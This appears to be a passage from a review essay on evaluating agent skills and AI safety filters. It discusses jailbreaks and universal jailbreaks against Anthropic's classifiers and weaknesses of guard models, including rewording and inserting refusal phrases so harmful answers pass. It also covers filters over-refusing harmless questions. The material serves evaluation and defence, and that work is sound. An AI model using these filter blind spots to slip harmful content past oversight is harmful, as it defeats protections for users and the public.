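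Researchers also differ in what they mean by testing an agent "with the skill". Han and colleagues load the skill into the agent's context at the start. Cheng and colleagues tell the agent to consult the skill, so their measured effect includes the effect of that instruction. Li and colleagues leave the agent to find the skill, and Dong and colleagues plan to compare a hand-picked skill with a whole installed library. A hospital that installs a skill among fifty others needs the whole-library test, because loading the skill at the start would measure how good the instructions are once the agent has read them, but not whether the agent ever opens the folder.

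When a task comes with several skills, the measured effect is that of the whole set, so *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) counts each set as a single unit.

A gain of ten points may mean more to an agent that already completes 85% of its tasks than to one that completes 20%. Li and colleagues therefore also report normalised gain, a measure they take from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics courses:

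normalised gain = (with − without) ÷ (1 − without)

The denominator is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the module. In SkillsBench, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, which gives

(0.505 − 0.339) ÷ (1 − 0.339) = 0.166 ÷ 0.661 ≈ 0.25

The skills closed about a quarter of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues report 25.5% rather than 25.1% because they calculate the gain for each configuration and then average the gains.

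Normalised gain can reverse a ranking. In one harness, skills added 15.8 points to GPT-5.5 and 16.8 to the weaker MiniMax M2.7, but the normalised gains were 32.6% and 20.5%. Losses are safer to report in plain points, because the formula turns a fall from 90% to 80% into −100% and a fall from 20% to 10% into only −12.5%.

Neither measure identifies the best system. Cheng and colleagues found that skills added 19.5 points to GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode harness and 11.9 in Codex, but Codex still had the higher final score, 54% against 44%. A hospital should compare final scores when choosing between harnesses, and use the gain from skills when deciding whether to add them to the harness it already has.

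### Telling an effect from chance

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so two sets of runs will usually differ a little even if the module does nothing. Han and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each skill and applied an exact sign-flip test to the ten differences.

The tester first assumes that the skill has no effect. Then which of the two runs on a task did better is a matter of chance, and each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of plus and minus signs. The tester calculates the average difference for every pattern. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the observed average.

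If a skill raises the score on all ten tasks, only two of the 1,024 possible patterns of gains and losses are as extreme: the observed one and its mirror image, with ten losses. This gives p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002, the smallest value possible with ten differences. If all the changes are the same size, nine gains and one loss give 22 patterns at least as extreme and a p of about 0.02. Eight gains and two losses give 112 such patterns and a p of about 0.11, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

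Tasks on which nothing changes weaken the test, because flipping the sign of zero does nothing. If a skill changes the result on only five of the ten tasks, there are 32 distinct sign patterns and p can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however consistent the changes are. In Han and colleagues' data, 69% of the pairs had identical results. They labelled 92 of the 98 skills "Ineffective", but rightly warn that this means only that they detected no consistent effect.

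Testing many modules creates the opposite problem. At a threshold of 0.05, a module with no effect has up to a one-in-twenty chance of being wrongly classified as helpful or harmful, so a hundred such modules would produce about five false results. Han and colleagues' overall test classified six of 98 skills as helpful or harmful, not many more than chance alone could produce. The result for the skill with the largest gain is more believable than some of the others, because the skill helped in all four configurations and Han and colleagues traced the improvement to a software library that agents used in every run with the skill but in only half the runs without it.

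They describe no correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by that number, which gives 0.05 ÷ 98, or about 0.0005. No skill could have met that threshold, since ten differences can't give a p-value below 0.002. A skill that helped on every task would need at least twelve tasks to meet it. Testing the six skills again on new tasks would be more practical, because few false verdicts would be repeated. The same caution applies to a hospital that tries a hundred skills and keeps the apparent winners, but much less to one that picks a single skill in advance and tests it.

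### How far results carry over

Chance also makes the evidence for the configuration view harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report that when they ran the same model in two harnesses, the effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign. But even if the skills had no effect in either harness, the measured differences would be noise, and about half of those that weren't zero would change sign.

Cheng and colleagues' corresponding figure has a similar weakness. On 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some of their nine configurations and hurt others, but each pass rate is based on three runs. If every configuration passed a task half the time and the skill had no effect, the nine configurations would still show at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss about 95% of the time. Many real tasks are more predictable than this, so the true number of reversals isn't zero, but it can't be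 determined from the 32 observed.

Averages over many runs are better evidence. The average gain in SkillsBench ranged from 4 to 26 points across 18 configurations. *When Agents Fail* (2026) scheduled 1,440 attempts with a library of 200 skills and 1,440 with a library of 900. The larger library lowered one harness's average result by 26.7 points and raised another's by 6.4. A skill's effect may therefore depend on what else the user has installed.

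Some effects carry over from one system to another. A skill about asyncio, a Python library for running tasks concurrently, lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in all four of Han and colleagues' configurations. In SkillsBench, skills raised the average score of every configuration. If a skill did badly in four other systems, a buyer has a good reason to avoid it, even without testing it in their own.

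### With and without a safety filter

*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) calls running the agent without the skill a "methodological requirement" for measuring usefulness, but its security tests have no such baseline. If an agent leaks a password in one of these tests, the result doesn't show whether it would have done so without the skill.

A paired test of a safety filter would send the same requests through the same system with the filter on and off, then judge what reached the user. Recall does not measure what the filter prevents, because it also counts blocked requests that the base model would have refused anyway.

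The hospital's filter catches 45 of 50 harmful questions, a recall of 90%. Suppose that the base model alone would refuse 40 of the 50 and answer the other ten, and that the filter catches six of those ten. Adding the filter then prevents six harmful answers. The share of harmful questions that get no harmful answer rises from 80% to 92%, which closes 60% of the gap to 100% (the normalised gain). With a base model that refused nothing, the same filter would prevent 45 harmful answers.

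Lost answers also have to be compared with what the base model would have done. If it would have refused 20 of the 100 harmless questions anyway, the pharmacists lose 80 useful answers because of the filter. The hospital needs to see both numbers and decide how to weigh them, because a filter that blocks everything would score best on harm prevented alone, and having no filter would score best on lost answers alone. Preventing six harms is worth losing 80 answers only if an average harm is more than about 13 times as bad as a lost answer. That may well be true of a fatal dose, but it is probably not true of a rude reply.

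The configuration view also needs a qualification for filters. An input filter that reads only the request gives the same verdicts whichever model it is used with, so its recall on a fixed set of requests doesn't depend on the model. For single questions, a tester can even run the filter and the unfiltered model separately on the same requests and combine the results, provided that the filter doesn't rewrite the requests it passes. Separate testing doesn't work for an output filter, because its recall depends on the model's answers. It also fails for longer exchanges, in which a blocked pharmacist may rephrase her question or a blocked agent may try another route. In those cases the tester has to run the whole system with and without the filter.

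### Too many configurations to test

One objection to this view is that nobody can test every configuration. Dong and colleagues' design has four harnesses, three levels of access to skills, memory on or off, four tasks and three repeats, which makes 288 runs per model. Eleven models require 3,168 runs, and those cover only four tasks. A system with 20 optional modules has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations for each model. Models also change often. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write skills lack the tools to tell whether a skill still works with a new model.

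This is a serious problem for a maker who wants to promise that a module works everywhere, but a much smaller one for a deployer, who has to test only its own configuration. If the hospital has ten realistic tasks and runs each three times with the skill and three times without, it needs 60 runs. Anthropic's *skill-creator*, itself a skill, can do much of this testing. Its skills.sh listing describes parallel runs with and without the skill being tested, which also record time and tokens. Cheng and colleagues want makers to publish the configurations they have tested, so that buyers can judge whether a reported gain is likely to apply to them. They also suggest keeping a set of representative tasks to rerun after each change.

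I find the reply convincing for ordinary usefulness, but someone at the hospital still has to write the tasks, decide what counts as a correct answer, and notice when a supplier has changed the model. Sixty runs are also too few to assess rare harms well. If none of the 30 runs with the skill produces a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be almost 10%, even if the runs were independent, which three attempts at each of the same ten tasks are not. To guard against such harms, the hospital would need far more cases, or a limit such as denying the agent permission to place orders.

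## Do safety filters catch harmful content they have not seen before?

Developers train a filter on examples they already have, but users then send it new ones. The best-documented success with new material is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests them mainly against jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works on most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

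### From written rules to a trained filter

The rules in the classifiers' constitution allow, for example, a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Claude uses these rules to write many harmless and harmful prompts and answers. Anthropic then translates the texts into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks to add variety. Each text comes with a label because Claude wrote it to fit a known category. Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers, and adds harmless questions written by a contractor to reduce wrong refusals.

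This method can cover requests that no attacker has made yet, if the constitution has a rule for them and Claude can imagine examples. It may miss attacks in a style that Claude wouldn't think of.

Anthropic's main automated test, from February 2025, used the same 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The share of prompts that worked fell from 86% to 4.4% with the classifiers, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to be statistically significant.

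However, many of the test prompts and much of the training data followed well-known attacks, so the 4.4% is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. Tests with people are better evidence, because people can invent new attacks. An early version withstood 183 participants for more than 3,000 hours, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Nobody got through in the first five days, but by the end four participants had detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them through a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants how well they were doing and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

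### The 2026 version

A year later, Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a system that it describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It developed the system in three steps.

The work began with an exchange classifier, which reads the user's prompt and then reads Claude's answer in that context, a few tokens at a time as Claude writes it. This classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read the answers.

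To cut the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to the large one. If it flags a harmless exchange, Anthropic pays for a second check but the user doesn't get a refusal, so the first stage can be made very sensitive.

The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads Claude's own activations. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

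p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, the probe learns W and b, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's researchers calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

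The formula is simple, but training a probe is harder because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often starts with harmless words. A probe trained to treat those words as signs of harm would interrupt many innocent conversations. The researchers therefore give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal.

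In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then depends on an average of the two scores, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination beat either part alone in Anthropic's tests, probably because the two make different mistakes.

The paper compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

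| Design | Added compute (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

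The large fall in added compute is credible. Anthropic puts the figure for the final system at roughly 1%. The company also claims that refusals fell by 87%, but it compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase measured in 2025. The table compares the designs more directly. In it, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

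The gain in robustness is less certain, because the rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. The oldest and newest designs had 14 between them. If both had the same true rate, there would be about a 15% chance of the newest having at most one of the 14, given how many attempts each received. Anthropic also changed the tests for the later designs. It replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would count in favour of the newer designs.

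None of the bounty hunters found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with a small classifier in front, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper's best evidence on unfamiliar attacks comes from a smaller test, which used about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. The probe let about 1.4% succeed. Some of the rest may have failed even without a filter, but the probe couldn't have learned these attackers' habits in training.

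Anthropic set the questions, paid the attackers and designed the grading in all of these tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't give their results separately. In the Fable 5 episode, outside researchers at Amazon got past the model's cybersecurity classifiers within three days of its release.

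### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Independent tests of guard models that anyone can download have been much less encouraging. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote 145 new ones for the study.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points. Young concludes that buyers should choose a filter by how well it generalizes to new prompts rather than by its overall accuracy.

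The two sets of prompts differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as their age. At least 500 of the public prompts are harmless, whereas all but ten of the new ones are harmful. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if novelty makes no difference to it. The score of Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one. This drop seems to come mostly from the different mix, because Young's totals imply that the filter caught little more than a fifth of the harmful public prompts and roughly the same share of the harmful new ones.

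Granite Guardian's small loss also looks less impressive because the filter was poor to begin with. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misjudged a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases, it started answering the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

Even counting only harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard went from catching about 91% of the public ones to about a third of the new ones, and the two next-best filters also caught far fewer. But this doesn't show that novelty was the cause. Many of the new prompts present a request as business or research, while many of the public ones are openly harmful, so the new prompts would probably have been harder to catch even if they had been public for years.

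Some of these prompts may not be harmful. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), a question most security trainers would willingly answer. Young reports close agreement among the annotators who labelled the prompts, but annotators can agree on a stricter policy than the one a filter learned.

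Young acknowledges most of these limits, including that a researcher may unconsciously write prompts that filters will miss. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. Young suspects that some filters had seen the public prompts in training, but can't prove it.

### Larger tests, with different problems

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 filters on 79,331 texts. The share of harmful texts caught (recall) ranged from 16% for a small hate-speech classifier to 84% for a version of Qwen3Guard with 4 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 25%.

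These numbers depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a text as harmful. About 85% of the texts come from one public collection, in which an automatic tool had scored each text for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of their texts would have been harmful, and with 0.7 only 25% would. The order of the leading filters stayed the same at every cut-off the researchers tried, but a recall of 84% is hard to interpret when the number of harmful texts can vary that much.

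Qwen3Guard's first place also depended on a labelling decision. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. With "controversial" counted as unsafe, the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless texts, compared with about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Since gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it is given, its low recall may partly reflect a mismatch between that policy and the toxicity scores.

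All four collections were public before the newest filters came out, so this study can't separate familiar content from new. Recall varied by subject, and on average the 14 filters caught 78% of texts about suicide and self-harm, 57% of health misinformation and 43% of threats.

Subject matters even more in Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *GUARDSET-X*. They collected over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote examples that break each rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same topics. Kang and colleagues scored 19 filters by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful:

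F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama Guard 4 scored 84 on cybersecurity and 5 on rules from the EU's AI Act. A filter can hardly flag violations outside the categories it learned, so the low score may reflect those categories as much as the filter's skill. Even so, it would be of very little use to an operator enforcing such rules. One version of IBM's Granite Guardian was far more consistent, scoring between 64 and 90 in all eight fields. Those fields don't include medicine, so a hospital would have to run its own test.

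Other filters miss familiar kinds of harmful content when its form changes. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guard models and found that simple changes to a prompt's wording got past most of them. They work at the European Commission's research centre, and none of the models tested was their own.

### Leaving out a whole data set

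Young's comparison does not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids part of this problem because it uses each dataset in turn as the new one.

Developers usually test a classifier by pooling all their data, shuffling it and setting some aside for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the pool into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. No test prompt appears in the training data, but other prompts from the same collection do, and these may share an author, layout and stock phrases with it.

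In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) instead trained classifiers on all but one collection of prompts and tested them on the one left out. The 18 collections held about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts, including attacks on agents that use tools. The classifiers were simple probes on the activations of open models, much like Anthropic's first stage but without its refinements.

He measured them by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.996 in the usual test, cross-validation, and 0.912 in a stricter test that left out whole collections. It ranked about 1 pair in 250 wrongly in the usual test and about 1 in 11 in the stricter one. On three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

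Results varied widely around the average. On one collection, accuracy was 97.9% when the training data included other prompts from it and 96.7% when it didn't. On another, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A developer who had run only the usual test could not tell which collection a customer's traffic would resemble.

Eleven of the collections contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. One harmless collection consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier could score well there by learning that office email is safe. Fomin trained another classifier to guess which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But collections that mix both kinds of prompt also showed large drops, so such shortcuts can't fully explain the drops.

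He then tried seven standard ways of making a classifier ignore where its examples came from. None came close to closing the gap, and the best improved the results by 0.7 points. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the collection made the classifier slightly worse, which suggests these directions also carry some information about harm.

The size of the drop may depend on how much the new data differs from the training data. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a filter that checks whether web agents follow a policy lost only two or three points when the researchers left one of five domains out of its training data. But all five domains came from the same data set, so the filter had already seen records made in the same way. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform on records from a different source.

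Fomin works at Zenity, a security company. His probes are simpler than the guard models that companies sell, and his study leaves out attackers who adapt to the filter. But he also ran one version of Llama Guard on the same prompts, and it flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, 28.9% of jailbreaks and 3.0% of harmless prompts. That may be good enough for a hospital that mostly wants to stop crude requests, but it would be a poor defence against anyone trying to get past the filter.

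### Learning the policy by heart

A filter may fail on new content because it has learned one particular policy rather than how to apply policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) compares filters trained on each of five image policies written for the study, from very permissive to very strict. In an extreme case, a filter trained in the ordinary way on the most permissive policy learned to call everything safe and scored 0% under each of the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the filter for correct verdicts, made the problem less severe.

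Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that guard models that receive a written policy with each request still overfit, which means they learn details of their training examples that don't hold elsewhere. These models should have less trouble with new content than other guard models, since a new policy comes with it. Google's ShieldGemma overfits, and so does Llama Guard, although its makers deleted categories from some training examples to prevent this.

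Liu and colleagues, mostly at Bloomberg, altered the policies in many more ways during training. Their filter has only 1 billion weights, but it matched or outperformed existing filters with 8 billion on policies it was not trained on. So at least part of the problem comes from how developers train filters, and a buyer may not need a bigger one.

More recent studies agree that reading the policy helps but differ on how much. LPG, a policy-reading filter made by Li and colleagues, scored 96 on one public collection outside its training data and 84 on another. They also report that filters with fixed categories got much worse when the policy changed. But in *UniGuard* (2026), adding safety policies to the filter's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same source as those policies. Its scores on two other tests rose only slightly, so a filter can get better at one kind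 of policy without getting much better at policies in general.

### Mistaking a polite refusal for a safe answer

Filters also learn surface features that happened to coincide with a label in training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one such feature to the training data.

Filters that judge answers need examples of both safe and harmful ones. Developers often get the safe examples by sending harmful prompts to a safety-trained model, which refuses, and the harmful examples from a model without safety training, which complies. In the resulting data set, refusals are almost always safe answers. WildGuardMix, a widely used public set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful".

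But an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content. Suppose the hospital's model replies that it can't advise on doses and then gives one anyway. A filter that judges the answer by its refusal will let the dose through.

Feng and colleagues inserted a refusal phrase into answers that people had labelled harmful, changing nothing else. They tried three phrases and counted a failure if any of them switched a filter's classification from harmful to harmless. For comparison, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals, such as a remark about the capital of France.

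WildGuard, a filter trained on WildGuardMix, caught 67.4% of the 282 harmful answers in their original form. The refusal phrases changed its verdict on 37.7% of all the answers, which is more than half of those it had caught. The other sentences changed its verdict on 0.7%, so the filter was reacting to the refusal, not just to an unexpected sentence. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public, had the same weakness, and it was usually worse in the smaller versions.

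Two filters did much better. They were trained on a more varied set, which includes thousands of safe answers that explain a danger or offer other help rather than simply refusing. Refusal phrases changed about 5% of their verdicts, only slightly more than the neutral sentences did.

Feng and colleagues also repaired existing filters, without retraining them, by finding and suppressing a few internal components that respond to the refusal phrases. Across seven filters, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the filters still recognised genuine refusals nearly as well as before. The repair also worked on a data set that the researchers hadn't used to find the components. However, it only fixes a shortcut that somebody has already discovered, and Fomin's results suggest there are many more.

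Anthropic's method gives some protection against shortcuts of this kind. Claude writes the harmless and harmful examples from the same constitution, so a classifier has fewer accidental differences between them to learn from. The contractor's harmless questions are an exception, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the other examples.

### Why Anthropic's results look so much better

Anthropic's classifiers refuse one ordinary exchange in 2,000 and let attackers obtain very little harmful content, while downloadable guard models often miss a third of harmful texts or flag a third of harmless ones. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

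The subject is probably the most important factor. Anthropic's classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon, for which experts can write fairly exact rules, while general guard models have to judge threats, insults and sexual content, which people disagree about. A narrow subject also makes a low refusal rate easier to achieve, because hardly any ordinary conversation is about chemical weapons. The rate can be much higher for harmless questions close to the blocked subjects, so a chemist is likely to be refused more often than the average user. Anthropic's researchers say that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, and Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

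The tests also count different things. Anthropic counts an attack as high-risk only if it gets past both Claude and the filter and draws detailed answers to most of eight questions. The outside studies test the filters alone and count every wrong verdict. A filter could miss many prompts and still do well by Anthropic's measure if Claude refuses most of them or if no single strategy works across several questions. Anthropic's classifiers also read the answer as it is generated, while the studies by Young and by Harsh and colleagues gave the filters only prompts.

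Whether the test data is public probably explains little of the difference in scores. Filters may have seen public prompts in training, but that would raise the downloadable models' scores, which are low. Anthropic's use of private data does make its results harder to verify.

Size doesn't explain much either, at least among the downloadable models. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between a filter's size and its recall, and in two families that Young tested, the smaller version was more accurate than the larger one. The effort put into a filter may matter more. Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its classifiers and has repeatedly rebuilt them in response, while the maker of a free guard model usually publishes it once and has no traffic of its own to learn from. Access to the guarded model also matters, since the probe needs that model's activations.

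### A test that would settle it

The most useful experiment would test whether Anthropic's classifiers work well because they cover so few subjects or because of the effort put into them. Someone could train an ordinary downloadable guard model on a constitution for the same few weapons, then have an independent party give both systems the same test. If the guard model did nearly as well, the narrow coverage would explain most of Anthropic's success, and a hospital could hope for similar results by writing exact rules for a few dangers of its own. If it did much worse, Anthropic's years of paid attacks and its access to activations would explain the difference, and few buyers could copy those.

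The testers would have to write the prompts after both makers had handed over their final versions. Several groups should work independently, each writing both harmful and harmless prompts on the same subjects, so that a filter couldn't distinguish harmful prompts by who wrote them. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, the groups should also write new prompts in the same style as old public ones. If a filter catches 90% of the old prompts and 80% of the matched new ones, about 200 harmful prompts of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

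Testers would need far more harmless prompts. A filter that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless prompts would make only about ten mistakes in 10,000, and the testers would need thousands more prompts on chemistry and biology, where most mistakes are likely. They should set every filter to the same false-positive rate before comparing recall. Then they should run the whole system with the filter on and off, and give skilled attackers a fixed number of hours to attack each version.

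## Do skills make agents better at the work they describe?

The two largest paired tests of skills had very different results. In SkillsBench, agents completed 33.9% of tasks without skills and 50.5% with them. In SWE-Skills-Bench, which covers only programming, skills raised the average score from 76.6% to 76.9%.

Both benchmarks have changed since they first appeared, but older figures are still cited. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 86 tasks for SkillsBench and 49 skills for SWE-Skills-Bench, but the current versions have 87 and 98. It also repeats a gain of 51.9 points in healthcare, a category SkillsBench no longer has, so a hospital shouldn't rely on that number.

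### Large gains on tasks chosen to need skills

To build SkillsBench, Li and colleagues collected 400 proposed tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87. Each task comes with data, a set of skills and a program that checks the result. The contributors estimated that 81 of the 87 would take a specialist at least an hour. Nobody tells the agent which skill to use, and the skills are not allowed to contain the answer or the commands that produce it.

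In one task, the agent has to use US Geological Survey records to find which river stations are at risk of flooding. The agency's standard method fits a log-Pearson type III distribution to each station's history. Without the skill, agents improvised simpler methods and passed 1.9% of the time, or one run in 54. The skill names the distribution and the software functions that fit it, and agents with the skill passed 68.5% of the time.

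The gains vary by field:

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
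| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that models rarely saw in training. That is plausible, but several of these field averages depend on one or two tasks. One software task improved by 92.6 points, which accounts for half of that field's gain. In cybersecurity, two tasks account for the whole gain, and the other five did slightly worse on average with skills. Across the benchmark, the ten tasks that improved most account for nearly half of the average gain. The other 77 still gained about 10 points on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on just a few tasks.

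Agents achieved this although, by the published counts, they opened at least one of a task's skills in only about 73% of the runs that offered them. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not what limits performance, but for some systems it probably is. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the open-source harness OpenHands, opened a skill in 54% of runs and passed 69% of those. It passed about 34% of the others, almost exactly its score with no skills installed. Some of that difference may come from which tasks led it to open a skill. Still, in Google's own harness the same model opened skills in 90% of runs and scored 8 points higher overall. These agents had only the few skills that belonged to the task, so a hospital agent with fifty would have a harder search.

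Agents did worse with skills on thirteen tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance. Li and colleagues read transcripts of such failures and found skills that prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would do. The transcripts make this explanation plausible, but the measured losses are too small to confirm it.

They also read transcripts from the ten tasks with the largest gains. The helpful skills contained things like working scripts with sensible default settings, the right data source and its quirks, and the exact file format that the checking program inspects. Gains from knowing the file format need some caution, because they will raise an agent's score even if its analysis is no better. In a workplace, passing on such requirements may be what a skill is for. But a skill from a public marketplace can't contain the hospital's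 own formats, so the hospital would have to write that part itself.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Writing a good skill takes an expert's time, so it would help if agents could write their own. Li and colleagues tried this in three configurations. In one session, an agent read the task, loaded Anthropic's skill-creator and wrote skills. It was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

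| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. In ten of twelve transcripts that Li and colleagues checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. If those transcripts are typical, harmful instructions in the agent-written skills don't explain most of the loss in these two configurations. Missing runs would explain at most about 3 points, even if all of them counted as failures.

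In Claude Code, both sessions shared one workspace, and creating skills interfered with completing the tasks. On one task, the first agent had already made a correct version of the requested file and left it in a temporary folder, as its instructions required. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

The audit did find one skill that misled an agent. The skill stated firmly that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. This is weak evidence that skills do harm, because ten days later the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success is also weak evidence that skills help. The skill's author had inspected the app that an agent would have to repair and listed the exact components at fault, so the skill was closer to an answer key than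 to a reusable procedure.

The experiment therefore shows that this two-step routine works badly. It doesn't test the more promising case, in which an agent writes a skill after doing a job successfully and an expert corrects the draft.

### Almost no gain from public programming skills

Han and colleagues started from skills instead of tasks, picking 98 public programming skills from a marketplace's leaderboards and pairing each with a real software project. A language model read each skill and wrote ten tasks that should call for it, along with tests for each task. Four agent configurations each attempted all 980 tasks once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. An agent's score on a task is the share of that task's tests it passed.

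The skills changed the average by 0.3 points overall and by less than one point in every configuration. Han and colleagues classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. Six detected effects are hardly more than the five or so that chance could produce among 98 skills at their uncorrected threshold of 0.05. If no skill had any effect, over a third of such studies would still find six or more. Two other statistical tests identified the same six skills, but they used the same data and threshold, so they can't rule out chance.

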